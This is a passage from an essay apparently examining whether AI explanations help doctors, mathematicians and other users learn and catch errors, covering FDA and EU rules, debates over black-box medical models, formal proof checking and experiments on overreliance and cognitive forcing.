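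A related argument is that explanations could help people who supervise AI keep their skills. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that when engineers automate a plant's routine work, they leave its operators to monitor the machinery and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over demands at least as much skill as the old job, but the operators get less practice. A radiologist who checks a model's reports all day is in a similar position. If each report came with reasons worth learning from, checking the reports might keep the radiologist's skill up.

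But checking can take less skill than doing the work, as it did for the small verifier in the prover-verifier games. The need for supervision is therefore a better argument for explanations that are easy to check than for explanations that teach. The supervisor still has to understand the question well enough to see when the model has misread it, as it did in the solution that makes Shawna's father 75.

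### The American test for medical software

American law contains a version of this argument. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines.
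- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA issued its current guidance on how to meet these conditions on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the last condition in other ways. It recommends that they explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it needs, how it arrives at recommendations, what data they relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the doctor relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing information. In one of the agency's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure names the guideline it follows, describes how the patient's details match the guideline's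 criteria and reports whether any expected information is missing from the medical record.

The FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the last condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance adds language on weighing both urgency and the level of automation under this condition. The agency would not enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, provided it meets the other conditions. It would regulate the same program if it predicted heart trouble in the next 24 hours.

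The test gives the argument only limited support. Software that fails it can still reach the market as a regulated device, so a doctor's own review is one safeguard among others under the law. The imaginary radiologist's model would fail however good its explanations were, because it analyses a scan. Much of what the agency wants doctors to see is evidence about testing, which people who care only about accuracy would also want. The condition also covers only what doctors are able to review. Nobody has to show that doctors do review it or learn from it, although the agency notes that some developers may need to test whether their display works for users.

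Some doctors seem to care far more about an algorithm's training data and validation than about its internal logic. *The black box and the physician* (Desmoulin, 2024) found this in 15 interviews with French professionals working on cancer and seven questionnaires from neurologists. One radiologist found a breast-scan tool "a little more open" than its rival because its makers had explained what its scores meant. A score of 63% meant that 63% of such images in their database had turned out to be cancer. All the participants had some part in medical AI projects, so they may not be typical. Their lack of interest in internal logic also does little to weaken the case for explanations, which rests on explaining the answer, not the model.

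### The European right to an explanation

The European Union has created a right to an explanation, mainly for people affected by certain decisions based on AI. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, they can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and access to essential services.

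This right helps a rejected job applicant challenge the decision, and it gives an organisation a reason to employ people who can explain its decisions. Article 13 is closer to the argument about professionals. According to Desmoulin, it requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It is less clear whether this extends to an individual doctor employed by a hospital, though Desmoulin thinks doctors' ethical duty of independence may bring them within it.

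Neither provision is fully working yet. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with the requirements in Article 13. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), these rules will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change Article 86, so the right formally exists before the rules that determine which systems it covers have taken effect. It is unclear what someone would get by invoking it today.

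### From reasons on the screen to reasons understood

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a reader can skim, forget or learn by rote even an excellent reason from a model. Suppose the radiologist remembers only that a calcified wall means a tapeworm. The radiologist could then miss an infection in the next patient's lung, where these cysts seldom calcify. A childhood on a sheep farm would still be relevant for that patient, but a reader can't tell from a bare list of reasons which ones apply to other cases.

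Chi and colleagues cite a review by Webb of 19 studies of students learning mathematics and computing in small groups. Students who gave detailed explanations tended to achieve more, but receiving explanations had few significant links with achievement. Stronger students may do most of the explaining, so this pattern alone is weak evidence that explaining helps students learn. In 21 experiments, which give stronger evidence, adding an instructor's explanations to worked examples brought minimal benefit on average, although the explanations helped more with understanding concepts than with learning procedures.

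Supporters of this view can reply that reading does teach people something. The pupils who only read about the circulation twice still gained 22 points, and practice with the test is unlikely to account for all of that. They can add that a chatbot's user, unlike the reader of a printed explanation, can object, ask what a word means or try out another case. Fan cites a trial with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores, mostly among those who had asked it to explain concepts. However, those people chose to ask, and may already have been keener to learn. Professionals can also connect a new reason to far more existing knowledge than schoolchildren can, though this most helps senior staff, who have the least to learn.

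This reply is a partial concession. If the benefit comes from asking questions and trying out cases, then it depends in large part on the user's own thinking, and the remaining disagreement is over how much of that thinking reading can prompt. That is an empirical question, as are the claims that untested cases are common, that reasons produce understanding and that models can supply good reasons. Only the claim that unfamiliar cases call for understanding is partly a matter of definition. The assumption with the weakest support, that readers absorb what they are shown, is not among the four premises.

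## The case that proven accuracy is enough

The argument for putting accuracy first doesn't depend on readers learning anything from explanations. Suppose a hospital has tested a model on thousands of liver scans and found it right 95% of the time, while a junior radiologist is right 80% of the time. If they disagree about the next scan, the patient seems safer with the model's diagnosis, whether or not it comes with an explanation.

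Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, come close to this conclusion. They argue that if AI systems surpass practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, practitioners will have an obligation to align their verdicts with the AI's, unless something outweighs that obligation. They then discuss the problem that nobody may be able to understand how such systems work.

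### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for this view in 2019. He was answering critics who wanted hospitals to avoid black boxes, programs whose workings nobody can follow, even when these programs are more accurate than simpler ones.

London pointed out that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to steady moods for half a century, though it is still unclear why it works. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend explainable AI in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, but they concede that such examples are a strong argument against banning opaque systems altogether.

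Doctors' reasoning is often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with several illnesses is going beyond what the trials tested, and may not be able to say which past cases shaped the decision. People can nearly always rationalise a decision afterwards, but many rationalisations may fit it. London argues that a program can also supply a rationalisation, if that is good enough from a doctor, and that most human decisions would also fail a standard that required every step to be retraceable.

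London's most troubling examples are treatments that doctors could explain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return, and only a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers also stopped a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them, who were at high risk of lung cancer, had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing protects patients better than a plausible theory, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

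These examples are a problem for explanations of the answer as well as explanations of the model. The surgeons' reasons were sincere and coherent, but a student who learned them would have learned something false. A language model that gives the accepted reasons for a treatment will repeat any mistakes in them.

The argument is weaker in fields where people understand causes well. London accepts, for example, that structural engineers can use their knowledge of loads and materials to show that a bridge will stand. Reasons matter even more in law, because a legal conclusion is correct only if statutes and precedents support it.

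London also attaches strict conditions to relying on a black box. Hospitals should use it only for the specific tasks for which it has been validated, much as regulators approve a drug for particular diseases. Developers should test it on data from several settings and compare it with standard care in trials that measure what happens to patients, and someone should keep checking it afterwards. A specialised program for reading liver scans might meet these conditions. A general chatbot mostly doesn't, because people ask it about anything, and its accuracy on liver scans may be a poor guide to its accuracy on lung scans or legal questions.

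### What a good test score can hide

London discusses a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as safer than average, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and fewer of them died. A hospital that used these scores to decide whom to admit might send those patients home. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model that let them see and change how much weight asthma carried. London replies that the program was right about what it predicted, the risk of death under usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question.

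That seems correct, but someone has to notice that the two questions are different, and an accuracy score won't show it. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, make a similar point with a program that perfectly separated photographs of huskies from photographs of wolves. An explanation of the model revealed that it relied on snow in the background. Testing it on photographs of wolves without snow would also have exposed the flaw, but someone would first have had to think that snow might matter.

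Hatherley and colleagues object that even an accurate model helps patients only if doctors respond well to its advice. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when following it would give better results, especially if the algorithm seems opaque. As an invented example, suppose doctors choose between two options with advice from a black box that is right 95% of the time. If they accept 80% of its right answers and reject half of its wrong ones, they are right 78.5% of the time. If an explainable model is right only 90% of the time, but doctors accept 92% of its right answers and again reject half of its wrong ones, they are right 87.8% of the time.

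London's conditions partly address this objection, since a trial that measured patients' health would show whether doctors were ignoring the model. But a hospital would still have to choose between persuading its doctors to use the black box and buying the model they would use.

Hatherley and colleagues add that doctors don't always value accuracy most. In interviews they cite, some pathologists saw AI as a way to point out suspicious areas, and one said that for this "it doesn't have to be very accurate". They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple, understandable models can often match the accuracy of black boxes, particularly on data that people have already organised into meaningful categories. Her argument is of little help with chatbots, because nobody has built a simple set of rules that can do what a large language model does.

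Their defence of explainable models doesn't transfer neatly to chatbots' reasons either. They warn that explanations added afterwards to a black box can be incomplete or misleading. They also complain that researchers have concentrated on why a program reached a judgement and neglected why the judgement is a good one. A chatbot's reasons at least address the second question, but only trials with doctors can settle whether those reasons make doctors respond better to advice.

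### Trusting the process without seeing inside it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of when people may believe the results of a program they can't follow. They call it computational reliabilism. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time, medical staff are justified in believing the next dose it calculates. Four kinds of evidence, which they adapt from earlier work on computer simulations, can show that a program is reliable:

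- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with data from experiments.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or merely one of its simplifying assumptions.
- **A history of successes and failures:** people look at how well the methods behind the program have worked before.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists evaluate the program and decide whether to approve it.

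None of this evidence requires anyone to trace the program's calculations. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that making the program more transparent would help much. Suppose a second program produces a heat map meant to show which parts of a mole led the first to diagnose skin cancer. The doctor needs a reason to believe the heat map, and the program that drew it may be just as opaque. A third program to explain the second would raise the same problem.

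This regress is a serious problem for explanations of the model, but it mostly doesn't affect explanations of the answer, because the radiologist can check the scan for a calcified wall.

Durán and Jongsma also distinguish between believing a result and acting on it. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The program's accuracy can't settle which doctor is right, so doctors still have to weigh the options, ideally with the family.

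### The commentaries and the authors' answer

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that a reliable program can become unreliable. They imagine a factory that causes severe cancers in one postcode, and a program that correctly learns to treat doubtful scans from there as serious. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the program may keep sending people for surgery they don't need. Overtreatment is hard to spot because a patient who recovers from needless surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. They add that many algorithms, unlike aspirin, change as they take in new information.

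A recommendation can also contain hidden value judgements. For example, a program's recommendation of chemotherapy may depend on a judgement about how much pain an extra month of life is worth. If neither the doctor nor the patient can examine the basis for the recommendation, they may not notice that judgement. Durán and Jongsma propose that the program rank several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, so that the patient has a real choice. This would help, but the ranking could still reflect someone's values.

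Véliz and colleagues also point out an apparent contradiction. Durán and Jongsma say that their theory doesn't require transparency, but in the same article they call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma describe their theory as a genuine alternative to transparency but don't explain that statement.

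Their answer does make the theory more flexible. They accept a suggestion from another commentator, Thomas Grote, that a program's estimate of its own uncertainty could count as further evidence. Though they are among the main defenders of reliability, they also say that doctors should at least understand the input data and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. Lang, in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, likewise accepts that reliability matters more than transparency but calls blind deference irresponsible.

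### When second-guessing the model pays

How good does that doctor have to be? The formula for team accuracy gives an answer for tasks with two options. Someone who always follows the AI is right as often as it is, a share p of the time. Judging each piece of advice does better only if

p × a + (1 − p) × r > p

where a is the share of right advice the person accepts and r is the share of wrong advice the person rejects. Moving the first product to the other side and dividing by 1 − p gives

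r > p × (1 − a) / (1 − p)

Put more simply, people who overrule the AI must be right in more than half of the cases where they do so. The required r rises quickly as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy (p) | Right advice accepted (a) | Wrong advice the person must reject |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | More than 40% |
| 80% | 95% | More than 20% |
| 95% | 95% | More than 95% |
| 95% | 99% | More than 19% |
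| 99% | 95% | Impossible |

An AI that is right 95% of the time gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. For each 1% of the right answers that a person rejects, they must therefore catch 19% of the wrong ones just to match the AI's accuracy. If the AI is 99% accurate, someone who catches all its mistakes but also rejects one right answer in twenty would be right more often if they always followed it.

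Even when a model is often wrong, people who judge its answers for themselves can do worse than if they had accepted them all. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, half of the model's answers to deliberately hard questions were wrong. Participants who saw explanations without sources needed to reject more than 21.8% of the wrong answers to score better than they would have by accepting everything. They rejected 17.2%, so they scored slightly worse.

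As models improve, an explanation has to be more selective to be useful, helping users reject wrong advice without also rejecting right advice. One that makes them warier in general will do harm, because nearly all the advice they reject will be right. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. Users need even more help when there are more than two options, because after rejecting a wrong diagnosis they still have to find the right one.

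### What the threshold leaves out

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose accepting a wrong answer leads to needless surgery, rejecting a right one leads only to a second scan, and the surgery is ten times as harmful. The threshold is then ten times lower. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a radiologist who accepts 95% of its right advice would need to reject only about a tenth of its wrong advice to be worth consulting. If the model is recommending urgent treatment, rejecting right advice may be the more harmful mistake, which would make overruling the model harder to justify.

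The formula also needs a value for p that fits the case. Suppose a model is right on 95% of liver scans but only 60% of lung scans. If the radiologist still accepts 95% of the right answers, she has to reject more than 95% of the wrong ones on livers, but only more than 7.5% on lungs. A radiologist who knows only the model's overall score can't tell which threshold applies. Durán and Jongsma note that the cancer program Watson for Oncology differed in reliability between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

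A model's average accuracy, however high, doesn't settle whether a particular diagnosis is right, but it is still the best guide if the radiologist knows nothing relevant that the model doesn't. Suppose, though, that the radiologist finds an old scan the model never saw, and it shows the same cyst unchanged for 20 years. The model's accuracy was measured on cases without that evidence. Overruling the model only for a specific reason like this could meet the threshold even when general second-guessing would not. An explanation could help by showing whether the diagnosis took the fact into account, provided the explanation is accurate on that point. Under Grote's suggestion, the model would instead estimate its uncertainty for each patient, without giving reasons.

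Someone also has to be responsible when an accurate model gets a case wrong. Yoon and colleagues imagine a well-validated model that misdiagnoses COVID-19 as a common cold, so a patient who needed a ventilator is sent home. They argue that a doctor who could see the model's faulty reasoning would bear more of the blame than one who couldn't. This argument shows that explanations affect who is responsible, but it doesn't show that they make patients safer.

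Finally, someone has to measure the model's accuracy. Testing a diagnostic model requires cases whose correct diagnosis has already been established, often by specialists who read the scans themselves. If every radiologist in a hospital simply followed the model, the hospital would eventually have nobody who could test its replacement or notice that its accuracy had slipped. Not every user needs those skills, since a smaller group of specialists could do the checking. But proven accuracy can't be enough for everyone, because those specialists have to be able to judge cases without relying on the model.

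### Proofs that are certain but not understood

Mathematics now offers a test of this view with most of the doubt about accuracy removed. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. A good track record shows only how likely the next answer is to be right, whereas Lean checks each proof individually.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one of its models, containing full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting Lean checks. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

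Even here, people have to check what the program has proved. Xena's guide gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean version that looks right at first glance is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. For some theorems, a reader has to work through thousands of lines of definitions to confirm that the statement is the intended one.

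A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, passed these checks. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, written with Claude, as more than 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts how dozens of people rebuilt it on their own machines, and how two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and didn't want to post an enormous unreadable document. By 25 November there was a version of about 113,000 lines, but mathematicians had still not absorbed the argument.

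The case for checking over persuasion is also stronger because people can miss flaws in their own proofs. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found serious errors in his published work years later. They had gone unnoticed because people rarely check hard technical arguments closely when they trust the author. Fukui, a psychiatrist, wrote out his proof about magic squares in the proof assistant Lean and discovered that it depended on a claim he had never proved.

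Even when a result is certain, a person may have to accept it on authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He is in much the same position as the woman in Hills's example, who accepts her friend's word about eating meat and would have to ask again about fish.

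Mathematicians also can't learn methods from a proof they don't understand. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a computer producing a valid but incomprehensible proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover modularity, the ideas that made the real proof important and now organise much of number theory.

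In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) makes the stronger claim that understanding can't be separated from usefulness. People who lack understanding don't know what to ask, so even a perfect source of answers will often answer the wrong question. Cohn therefore calls an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". The claim is too strong in general, since aspirin relieved pain before anyone understood how it worked. But it fits research well, and also the pneumonia program, whose correct predictions would have harmed patients if doctors had taken them as answers to a different question.

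De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, conclude that a proof should be something people can understand and share. That seems a poor reason not to call the Riemann result a proof, since it establishes that the hypothesis is true. Their underlying complaint still holds if we do call it a proof, because mathematicians also want to know why the hypothesis is true. A patient with a tapeworm mostly wants to be rid of it, so proven accuracy gives the patient nearly everything they came for. It gives the mathematician much less, and a radiologist who has to treat the next patient is somewhere in between.

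A checked proof doesn't guarantee that the written explanation alongside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's result on the equations for fluid flow and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. A program translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. A student who learned from the written version would then be relying on steps Lean never checked.

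People also need time to understand a proof, even after it has been checked. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call OpenAI's release industrial pollution, partly because so many unread proofs compete for limited human attention. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is far more welcoming, but reports that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. One of them was for the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards it for years, thought the paper was impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model about one step, it put together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. The paper came with a Lean certificate, but Moshkovitz still had to work out how the proof went.

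## The case that explanations teach only when the user must work out the answer

People who hold the third view think learning from an explanation usually takes the kind of work Moshkovitz had to do on that proof. They argue that readers learn little from reasons on a screen unless they need those reasons to get something done.

Suppose the junior radiologist has 40 scans to report before lunch, and the model's output for one of them begins with a diagnosis of tapeworm infection. The next three sentences cite the smaller cysts, the calcified wall and the sheep farm as evidence. These may be excellent reasons, but the radiologist can finish the report without them. If the model gave only those three sentences, the radiologist would have to think about what each detail meant to work out the diagnosis.

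The argument is that people learn from an explanation only by thinking it through, and few make that effort once they have the answer. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) cites a study of two navigation displays that is consistent with this. Both displays showed people their position on a map, and one added arrows showing when to turn. People found their way equally well with either display, but they learned more without the arrows.

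A strict version of this view requires the model to withhold its answer, while a looser one allows the answer if the explanation leaves the user some thinking to do.

### Four ways of engaging with an explanation

*The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) sorts what learners do into four modes, whose initials form its name. The table's last column applies the scheme to chatbots.

| Mode | What the learner does | With a textbook | With a chatbot |
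|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Receives information | Reads silently | Reads the answer |
| Active | Handles the material without adding to it | Underlines sentences | Copies out the steps |
| Constructive | Produces ideas that the material doesn't contain | Explains a passage in their own words | Writes down why a step follows |
| Interactive | Exchanges such ideas with a partner | Debates the passage with a classmate | Proposes a reason, meets an objection and revises it |

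Chi and Wylie predict that people learn least in the passive mode and more in each successive mode. They suggest that passive learners tend to store new information separately from what they already believe. In one of their examples, a student who had read about blood clotting correctly explained that platelets form a scab over a cut. But when the researcher asked for her own theory, she said the heart stops sending blood to the damaged vessel until it heals.

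A computer program can be the partner in the interactive mode, but only if the learner also contributes ideas. Choosing an option from a menu counts only as active. By this standard, a student who pastes in a homework question and reads the reply is mostly passive, even though the exchange looks like a conversation.

The evidence for the ranking is mixed. In *Questioning central assumptions of the ICAP framework*, Thurn, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2023) object that visible behaviour is a poor guide to thought, since a student listening quietly may be thinking hard and one copying from the board may not be thinking. Chi and Wylie accept that this happens but expect behaviour to be a good enough guide most of the time. Thurn and colleagues also cite a study of 42 engineering students that found a negligible difference between the interactive and constructive modes, and experiments in which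 11- and 12-year-olds learned algebra better from direct instruction than from carefully designed materials for working alone. These objections do not refute the third view, which concerns thinking rather than visible activity, but they are a reason not to assume that a chatbot teaches better simply because it makes users type more.

### Three experiments with meals

Gajos and Mamykina tested this view directly. They showed people two meals and asked which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each person got three questions on every fact. The first tested what they already knew, the second came with some form of help or feedback, and the third tested them again without help. Most people finished in about six minutes.

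The help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. The researchers told participants that it was right most of the time, but it was always right. For other facts, the same participants answered the second question without the AI and then saw "Correct" or "Not quite", either alone or with a one-sentence explanation.

The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

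improvement = (after − before) / (1 − before)

"Before" is the share of first questions a person got right, and "after" is the share they got right later. Someone who goes from 50% to 75% scores 0.5. For people who got worse, the researchers divided the drop by the starting share instead. They calculated the score once from the second questions, to measure immediate help, and once from the third, to measure learning.

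| What the AI showed | Immediate help | Learning | Learning from a verdict alone | Learning from a verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| The same, after the person's own answer | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

In the first experiment, 251 people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together. They made better decisions than with the recommendation alone (effect size r = 0.22, where 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium), but showed no detectable extra learning. In the second experiment, 268 people answered first and could then change their answer. Their decisions improved more (r = 0.31), but they again learned no more than from the recommendation alone (r = 0.04).

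In the third experiment, 221 people saw only the explanation. For example, they might read that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates and then have to choose a meal themselves. This improved both their decisions (r = 0.31) and their learning (r = 0.23). A replication found the same pattern, though the paper gives its number of participants as both 300 and 270.

These results support the view, but the last column of the table counts against the strict version. People learned about as much when they answered, saw whether they were right and then read the explanation. With only two meals to choose from, "Not quite" reveals the answer, so people can learn from an explanation that comes with the answer.

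Answering first wasn't enough by itself, though, because people in the second experiment also answered first and then read the same kind of explanation. One difference is that people who got feedback found out whether they had been right, while those using the Meal Assistant got a suggestion they believed could be wrong. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback on their own performance more carefully than optional advice, or may pay more attention to information they think comes from human experts.

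The third experiment also demanded little thinking. Once people know that milk is high in carbohydrates, they only have to find the meal with milk in it. A real diagnosis has many possible answers, and an explanation that settles a choice between two may not be enough to choose among ten. The researchers also never compared the three AI designs within one experiment, and on-screen arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment but to the recommended answer in the others. They doubt that the arrows mattered much, since people learned from the explanations in the feedback without arrows.

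### Making people think before they see the advice

Asking people to answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a program so that users have to think for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forms of it. One hid the AI's suggestion until the user clicked a button, one asked users for their own answer first, and one made users wait 30 seconds while a message claimed the AI was processing the image.

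The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who had immediately seen its suggestion and explanation found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs. Forcing also reduced the share who accepted the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of those meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy.

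This experiment didn't measure learning, and the later result from Gajos and Mamykina suggests that reduced overreliance doesn't prove that people learned. They think people who commit to an answer may trust their own knowledge more without combining it with the AI's information. Professionals, such as dermatologists who diagnose before seeing an AI's answer, have more knowledge to draw on and may respond differently.

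### Explaining the mistake a person is likely to make

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried to make people think without hiding the answer. Their program compares the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. This addresses the main difficulty with contrastive explanations, which is knowing what the reader had in mind. It has four modules:

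1. The task model chooses an answer.
2. The human model predicts the likeliest different answer from a person. The researchers trained it on choices that ordinary people had made without help.
3. The contrast module works out where each of the two answers is better.
4. The presentation module, which uses GPT-4, turns those differences into a short explanation and fills in small pieces of background knowledge.

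The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The AI recommends Pilates, while the human model predicts that many people would choose resistance training.

To compare them, the contrast module scores how well each exercise suits Natalie on each point, weights the scores by importance and subtracts one set from the other. With invented scores, the calculation might look like this:

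| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable intensity | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Suits her preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | +2 |

The explanation, which leaves out the rows where the difference is zero, is that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility, which Natalie also wants. An ordinary, one-sided explanation is that pilates suits her fitness, helps with both goals, and usually takes place indoors in a group. That may all be true, but someone who was thinking of resistance training wouldn't learn from it what they had overlooked.

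The experiment had 628 participants, who answered five questions alone, then 14 with help, then another five alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. These are the average scores on the final five questions, adjusted for how people did on the first five:

| What people saw during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| The AI's choice with a one-sided explanation | 39% |
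| The AI's choice compared with a random alternative | 41% |
| The AI's choice compared with the person's own earlier answer | 43% |
| The AI's choice compared with the predicted human answer | 47% |

People who saw the comparison with the predicted answer learned significantly more than those who saw the one-sided explanation (p = 0.02). The two groups were about equally accurate while the AI was helping (56% and 58%, respectively). The effect on learning was modest, at 0.35 standard deviations, or eight percentage points, which is less than half a question per person on a five-question test.

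It is also uncertain how much the prediction itself contributed. The six-point advantage over a random alternative was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was usually a sensible option, so it was hard to outperform. They also used one model of the average person and think a model of each individual might do better.

The researchers dropped people from the AI groups if they scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but they describe no such rule for the group without AI. This may make the AI groups look better than they were in comparisons with the no-AI group, though it should matter less for comparisons between kinds of explanation.

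The people who learned most had the AI's answer in front of them. People who had to answer first did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant. This is evidence against the strict version of the third view and for the looser one, which holds that readers need a reason to think, even if they can already see the answer. But learning from the comparison did not help people resist bad advice. They accepted 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions, the same share as people who read one-sided explanations.

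### Evidence for and against, but no verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that AI systems withhold their recommendations altogether. He imagines two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. He thinks most explainable AI behaves like Bluster, and that cognitive forcing only delays Bluster's advice.

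Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI". In his example, a doctor has to choose among seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion. The program highlights three plausible ones, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the program might list the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then examine another diagnosis in the same way, and makes the final decision.

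Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate such evidence with a formula called weight of evidence:

weight = log [P(sign, given this diagnosis) / P(sign, given any other diagnosis)]

In an invented example, bleeding occurs in 30% of basal cell carcinomas and 10% of other lesions. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm, about 1.1, is the weight that bleeding adds in favour of the diagnosis. Itching occurs in 10% of these carcinomas and 20% of the other lesions, so its weight is about −0.7 and it counts against the diagnosis. If the signs are independent, the program can add the weights, which leaves 0.4 in favour. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that applies the same method to images of skin lesions.

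Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and the third saw evidence for each of the three price levels without a prediction.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
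|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for every price | 53.3% | 24.4% |

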